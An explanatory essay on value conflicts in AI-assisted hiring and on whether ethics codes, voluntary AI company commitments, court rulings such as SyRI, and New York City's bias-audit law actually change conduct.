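An employer with separate results for fairness and privacy may learn that one vendor's software is fairer and another's protects privacy better, but still not know which to buy. Statements of principle often ignore such conflicts. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) objects that some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain their results. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that comes with a full explanation.

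### Three conflicts in hiring

Transparency can conflict with privacy. Galina Meister, the software developer whose case reached the EU's Court of Justice, wanted to know whom the company had hired instead of her. A full answer would have helped her test her suspicion of discrimination, but it would also have revealed details of another applicant's career.

Measuring fairness can conflict with limits on collecting sensitive data. An employer cannot find out whether its software rejects disabled applicants more often unless it knows who is disabled, and many applicants would rather not say. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on health, ethnicity and religion. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, such as anonymised records, would not work, and must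 delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Using a larger model can conflict with sustainability. A model that reasons at length may make better sense of an unusual career than a small, quick one. But Microsoft's researchers estimate that long reasoning uses about 13 times as much electricity per query.

### Which conflicts better design can remove

Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where nobody can get more of one value without losing some of another, from conflicts that arise only because of current technology or social conditions. In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, they divide conflicts into three kinds:

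- In a true dilemma, the act that serves one value damages the other. Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, cannot both bury her brother and obey the king who has forbidden it.
- In a dilemma in practice, people lack the knowledge, tools or time to serve both values.
- In a false dilemma, another option exists and people have overlooked it. For example, a company may claim that it has to sacrifice privacy without having studied the alternatives.

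The three conflicts in hiring are mostly dilemmas in practice, but each contains a smaller conflict that is harder to remove.

| Conflict | What better design can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and privacy | Explain a rejection from the applicant's own data | If only two people applied, any comparison reveals the other's result |
| Measuring fairness and protecting sensitive data | Have an outside body hold the data and give the employer only totals | Some applicants don't want to tell anyone, and a total for a group of one identifies that person |
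| Larger models and sustainability | Use a small model for clear cases and a larger one for the rest | Each use of the larger model still takes more electricity |

Fairness criteria necessarily conflict whenever groups differ and predictions are imperfect. But according to the Nuffield report, it is still an open empirical question how much accuracy developers must give up to make a system understandable.

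An employer that faces a dilemma in practice can accept a trade-off now, or wait and pay for research into a better method. It has a motive to call the dilemma a true one, because then it needn't pay for the research. A regulator should therefore ask which alternatives the employer tried.

### Choosing without a common scale

Where a strict trade-off remains, someone has to decide how much of one value to give up for another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Many philosophers now apply this idea to options, calling two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

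Suppose one screening system explains every rejection in detail but keeps applicants' data for 36 months, while another gives only brief reasons but deletes the data after a month. A manager thinks neither is better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the first, such as keeping the data for 35 months, would make it the better choice. But the manager would probably still be undecided, which suggests that the systems were not equally good.

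The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out this "small improvement argument" and several replies. One is that the manager may know too little about the systems. Another is that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, with no definite answer in borderline cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

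The manager can still choose for good reasons. She can reject any system that is worse than another in every respect. The economist Amartya Sen holds that she is justified in choosing any option that is not worse than any other. Chang adds that when two options are on a par, committing to one gives her a new reason to stick to it.

Without such a commitment, she could exchange the first system for a slightly worse version of the second, and later exchange that for a slightly worse version of the first. Neither exchange seems unreasonable on its own, but together they leave her with a worse version of what she had. The philosopher John Broome replies that she may change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice. An employer should therefore record how it settled a conflict and why, so that the next manager either follows the decision or openly rejects it.

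### Weights, firm limits and proportionality

Engineers often give each value a weight and add up the scores. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car chooses its path by combining safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency into one number. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

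An employer could do the same with two screening systems. The first scores 8 out of 10 for fairness and 4 for privacy, and the second scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second has the higher total, 6.5 to 6.0. If fairness counts for 60%, the first does, 6.4 to 6.2. The method is quick and consistent, but here the choice depends on the weights, and the scores don't show which weights are right. Wang also objects that a single total makes all options comparable, so the software cannot identify a hard choice that a person ought to think about.

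Analysts can instead leave the values unweighted and discard only the options that are worse than another on every value. Wang cites researchers who simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers in the United States. They showed which policies offered the best available combinations of few deaths and equal access across regions, and left the final choice to policymakers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI system choosing among the remaining options must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

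Ranking the values avoids having to assign them weights. But under a strict ranking, any gain in the higher value justifies any loss in the lower one. An employer that ranked privacy above transparency would have to withhold every explanation if doing so improved privacy even slightly.

Setting a few firm limits and leaving the rest open is more workable. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and an employer can't escape the ban by showing that its system saves money. HUDERIA similarly includes the option of abandoning a system that is incompatible with human rights. Firm limits are predictable, but most conflicts in hiring involve practices that the limits allow, so they still need another method.

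Courts usually settle conflicts over rights by proportionality, which examines a particular measure in steps. Suppose a city council wants software to read the social media posts of everyone who applies to be a youth worker. A judge would ask:

1. Legal basis: does a law allow this, and is it clear enough for applicants to foresee it?
2. Legitimate aim: is the council pursuing a proper purpose, such as protecting children?
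3. Suitability: does reading the posts help to identify dangerous applicants?
4. Necessity: would something less intrusive, such as a criminal record check, work as well?
5. Fair balance: if the software would catch a few more dangerous people, does that justify reading years of everyone's posts?

The council must pass every step. Only the last step involves weighing, and by then the judge has ruled out measures that are pointless or needlessly intrusive. The judge has no common scale for this weighing either, but must publish reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal.

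### How the court decided the SyRI case

The Hague District Court (2020) applied a version of this test to SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The law allowed the government to combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. The system gave points for each sign of risk, and analysts examined the cases that passed a threshold. The ministry could then file a report marking someone as worth investigating and keep it for two years without having to tell the person.

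| Step | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | It left open whether the law was clear enough, because the law failed anyway |
| Legitimate aim | Nobody disputed the aim, and the court accepted a pressing need to fight fraud, including €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud |
| Suitability | SyRI was not unsuitable, and the state did not have to prove its effectiveness in advance |
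| Necessity | The claimants had not shown that stricter checks on benefit applications would make SyRI unnecessary |
| Fair balance | The law failed, because it lacked sufficient safeguards for private life |

At the last step, the court weighed the country's economic well-being against private life, and the system's lack of transparency decided the case. The state had kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. The judges therefore could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and they found it hard to see how anyone could contest a report.

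The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigrant background. It found that nobody could tell from the law whether the safeguards against this were sufficient, though it did not find that such discrimination had happened.

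The court also criticised the lack of independent review before each project. The participating agencies decided for themselves whether their data were needed, and the committee advising the minister represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

In this case transparency supported privacy, since people can hardly protect their private lives from a system they can't examine. The court never had to say how much intrusion a given amount of fraud would justify. It did not order the state to publish the risk model, and it left room for other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. A new law might, for example, let an independent body inspect the model in confidence.

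The judgment did less for people who object to such profiling altogether. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls it "somewhat disappointing" that the court accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need.

### Who decides

In hiring, the vendor and the employer usually settle conflicts between values before any applicant hears about them, much as the Dutch agencies did. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that such choices are political, because the people involved have different interests and unequal power. The Nuffield report recommends public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through a controversy. The aim is trade-offs that respect people's rights and are publicly defensible, even if imperfect.

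Surveys are a cheaper way to find out what people want. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each person imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose 11 times between two systems. Each system came with four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics frameworks. This forced people to make trade-offs, whereas in an ordinary survey they could call every principle important.

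The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each principle, with solidarity, the least popular, set at zero. If two systems differ only in that one offers a given principle and the other offers solidarity, the expected share choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^−β).

| Principle | β | Expected share preferring it to solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 56% |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 54% |
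| Transparency | 0.155 | 54% |
| Responsibility, including accountability | 0.124 | 53% |
| Dignity | 0.077 | 52% |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | 50% |

The ranking is fairly clear, but the differences are small. Even privacy would move only six people in a hundred away from an even split. Preferences also varied by country and by use. The coefficient for privacy was 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, where fairness and transparency came first. Fairness was the top principle for bank loans, while avoiding harm mattered more in medicine than in other uses. Sustainability ranked low in all four countries.

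Carroll and colleagues also sorted people by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47%, which they call "ethically disengaged", responded to hardly anything except responsibility. These people may trust institutions to oversee AI, as the paper suggests, but some may have found the one-line descriptions too vague or clicked through quickly. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform, which could explain part of the difference between countries.

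The study is a poor guide to hiring because it asked people about systems they would use themselves, and applicants don't choose the employer's software. A majority's preferences also can't settle what a company owes to a minority or to future generations, who can't take part in surveys.

### Whether the values are the same everywhere

Critics object that the frameworks come mainly from Europe, North America and parts of Asia. The Nuffield report accepts that Western traditions frame much of the debate, and shows how a familiar value such as privacy can be seen differently elsewhere. Some Buddhist traditions, for example, regard belief in an independent self as an illusion and have encouraged people to share their secrets to overcome this belief.

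Ubuntu, a southern African tradition, holds that a person is a person through other people. The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi drew on it in 2020 to criticise AI ethics for starting from separate, rational individuals. Someone who holds this view might judge a screening system's fairness partly by whether it cuts a community off from work. They might also think that accountability for a wrongful rejection requires the employer to repair the relationship as well as pay compensation. Confucian ethics starts from people's roles and the duties attached to them, and values harmony between people who differ. On a Confucian reading, an employer could owe rejected applicants an explanation because of its role towards them, whether or not they claim a right to one.

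These are tendencies within traditions, and the Nuffield report warns against assuming that everyone in a culture shares them. The international texts aren't purely individualist either. One of UNESCO's four values is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

The main reply to the critics is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as van de Poel argues for design requirements. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain had described something similar in the 1940s, when people with opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why. For example, a follower of Ubuntu, a Confucian and a European liberal could all accept that a person should review contested rejections.

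But Sunstein was mainly defending agreement on particular outcomes and fairly specific principles, whereas AI frameworks often agree only on abstract words. Whittlestone and colleagues add that even this agreement may exist only because the groups read similar papers and built on one another's work.

People who agree on a specific rule can still disagree about how to apply it if they support it for different reasons. Suppose two people have signed a statement that job applicants have a right to human review, and an employer offers a faster decision to applicants who waive that right. Someone who supports review because it respects each applicant's choices may see nothing wrong with the offer. Someone who supports it because a community owes each of its members a hearing may want to forbid the offer. The statement they signed doesn't settle the question, so a legislature or a court will have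 to decide.

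## Whether commitments to values change conduct

After a legislature or court decides what employers owe applicants, employers still have to act on it. Researchers have studied whether people keep commitments ranging in strength from a professional code of ethics to a city law with daily fines.

### A code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, intends its code of ethics to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with the full text a click away. They told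 the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most based on questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or "unsure".

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario. In one resembling Volkswagen's emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code and 21 of the 56 without it would have written software to cheat a test.

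With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the Volkswagen scenario runs from 13 percentage points less cheating with the code to 24 points more. The code is therefore unlikely to prevent most cheating, but it might prevent some. The control group had also heard that the company was ethical, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance. It also measured what people said they would do after reading a code once, for an imaginary employer that could not dismiss them. McNamara and colleagues report that in other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

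A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Perhaps a vivid example teaches people more than a principle does. But the researchers did not control who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous.

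### Promises by AI companies

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using what they had published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

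The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot exceed 21%.) They scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

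Like the transparency index, these scores depend on what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well might score poorly because it sensibly doesn't reveal how. A company might also earn a point it hardly deserves. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

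The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. To find out whether signing made a difference, researchers would have to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

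Vague wording made the commitments difficult even to score. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", but the White House did not explain what counts as empowering them. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 scores and blamed much of the disagreement on such wording.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a more precise promise, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. By November 2025, eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The promise was precise enough that anyone could see who had broken it, but the eight companies still did not comply.

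The frameworks themselves are much less precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had done what it promised. So a company can keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing one that commits it to very little.

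### What governments report

In 2024, the OECD reviewed how far national policy had followed its principles. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye said theirs drew on the principles. The OECD also counted 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in its database and took the number as evidence of commitment.

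The principles have probably influenced what governments write. It is much harder to tell from the database whether they have influenced how anyone uses AI. Governments supply the information themselves in a twice-yearly survey, and the total number of initiatives grows whenever another country starts to report. Five of the OECD's ten principles are recommendations on national policy, one of which is to invest in AI research, so a grant to a robotics laboratory can count as an initiative just like a law on contesting decisions.

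The number of policy initiatives a country has does not measure their effects. A country that published ten strategies would have ten initiatives, while one that hired inspectors who made 500 employers correct their screening software would have one. Comparing their effects would require evaluating the policies, and the OECD found that arrangements for doing so were "still rare". Canada was one of the exceptions, with an observatory that monitors its strategy.

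UNESCO's evidence also comes largely from the governments concerned, because its constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations. In September 2026, nearly five years after the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on AI, UNESCO held a forum in Riyadh to explore how to put ethical principles into practice, as its deputy director-general described it, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

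### New York City's bias-audit law

A specific legal duty ought to change conduct more than a stated commitment to values does. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

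That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

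It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but nobody can know this, because the law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same screening software:

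| What each part of the application counts for | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Software's score | 40% | 30% |
| Recruiter's reading of the CV | 30% | 35% |
| Practical test | 30% | 35% |
| Does the law cover the software? | Yes | No |

An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has broken the law or doesn't use hiring software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They found 18 audits among 391 employers. If only 30 of those employers used tools that the law covers, the compliance rate would be 60%. If 300 did, it would be 6%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

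Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Auditors told another research team that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits may therefore be mostly those with favorable results.

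A later search found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search took hundreds of hours and had found 116 by November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software falls outside the law, so the gap does not show what share of companies violate it.

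### Who enforced it

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement and relied mainly on complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the work and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

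In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These companies had already published audits, so they were probably among the more cooperative.

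Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for a consultancy that sells the kind of audit the law requires, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while Timko and Schmidt say the Comptroller found that enforcement without complaints was allowed but rare.

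The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, and often found neither. This suggests that some applicants don't complain because they don't know that software scored them.

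### How an audit can change nothing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public life, and argued that people value audits partly for the comfort they give, regardless of what the audits find. Auditors can seldom examine a whole activity, so they examine the organisation's controls over it, and the organisation learns to produce what they look for. Power called such audits "rituals of verification".

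He thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation can keep the audit separate from its real work, so that a compliance officer satisfies the auditor while recruiters carry on as before. Or the audit can take over the work, so that recruiters spend their time on whatever the auditor will count.

New York's law makes the first outcome easy. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, change nothing and still satisfy that law. The ratio may also miss a great deal. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools whose published results look acceptable could often breach the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data are taken into account. Suppose 60 of an employer's 260 applicants did not state their sex:

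| Applicants selected | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Among those who did not | 12 of 20 | 4 of 40 |
| Among all applicants | 62 of 120 | 46 of 140 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports a ratio of 0.84. The true ratio is 0.64.

Six of the 15 industry professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned a lack of systematic testing for bias. Five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough, though seven thought that fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat.

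An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that audits can change conduct. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit when the true ones were well above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how audits worked for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The other factories faced the same limits and penalties, so the improvement came from how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

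Bias is harder to measure than smoke, and a regulator could not repeat an auditor's calculation without the employer's data. But in New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs before the experiment.

### Duties that changed a system

New York's law changed the conduct of at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had dropped them for jobs in the city to comply. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may have been more or less biased than it was.

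The EEOC has enforced long-standing age discrimination law against hiring software. iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The EEOC sued, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the people it had rejected. The case was unusually simple because someone had written the age limits into the software. Few applicants could expose a subtle statistical bias by changing one detail in an application.

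Even a non-binding principle can help change conduct if someone invokes it. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, whose software analysed applicants' faces in video interviews. The complaint relied partly on the OECD's AI principles. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it added little to the software's predictions and was not worth the concern it caused. The Commission had announced no action against the company, so bad publicity and the analysis's small predictive value probably mattered more than the legal threat.

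### What the successful duties had in common

Some commitments changed conduct and others did not. The difference might lie in how specific they were, whether an outsider checked them, what consequences a breach had, and who could complain.

| Commitment | How specific | Outside checker | Cost of a breach | Who could complain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code, in the experiment | General principles | None | None | Nobody | No detectable difference |
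| White House commitments | Mostly vague | Researchers, using public evidence | Bad publicity | No formal procedure | Partly kept; effect unknown |
| New York's bias-audit law | Exact calculation, loose scope | City agency with little expertise | Up to $1,500 a day, rarely enforced | Applicants, if they knew | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| US law on age discrimination, in the tutors' case | Clear ban | EEOC | $365,000 | Rejected applicants | Company settled |
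| Right to private life, in the SyRI case | Broad | Court | Loss of the system | Campaigners and citizens | Government stopped using it |
| Gujarat's pollution limits, after the reform | Numerical limits | Independently paid auditors | Fines or closure | Not needed for an audit | Pollution fell |

A specific rule does not always change conduct more than a broad one. The right to private life is very broad, but a court could decide what it required and stopped SyRI on that basis. New York's law prescribes an exact calculation and has had little visible effect. A specific duty makes a breach easier to prove, but someone still has to investigate whether one has occurred.

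An outsider who can demand evidence and impose consequences seems to matter most. The tutors, the welfare claimants and the people living near Gujarat's factories all had such an outsider. A right to complain helps when the regulator doesn't know where to look, but New York shows that it does little for people who can't tell that anything happened to them. In Gujarat nobody had to complain, because auditors visited anyway.

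These cases are few, and the successes are better known than the failures. The features also tend to occur together, since a legislature that sets a heavy fine usually pays for inspectors too. Only the Gujarat experiment changed one part of the arrangement while holding the rest constant.

Newer American hiring laws differ from New York's. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has treated the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions as a civil rights violation, so an employer there can't comply merely by publishing a bad audit result. Illinois also requires notice, but by June 2026 it had postponed its detailed rules on what the notice must contain. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when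 judging a discrimination claim, which gives the employer a reason to test before anyone sues.

New York may soon provide a better test of enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has also gained money and staff. If the department takes up the bias-audit law, researchers could repeat the search of the 391 employers and see how much active enforcement changes compliance with the same law. Some employers would probably publish their first audit. Others could still avoid the audit requirement by giving the software's score slightly less weight than the interview.
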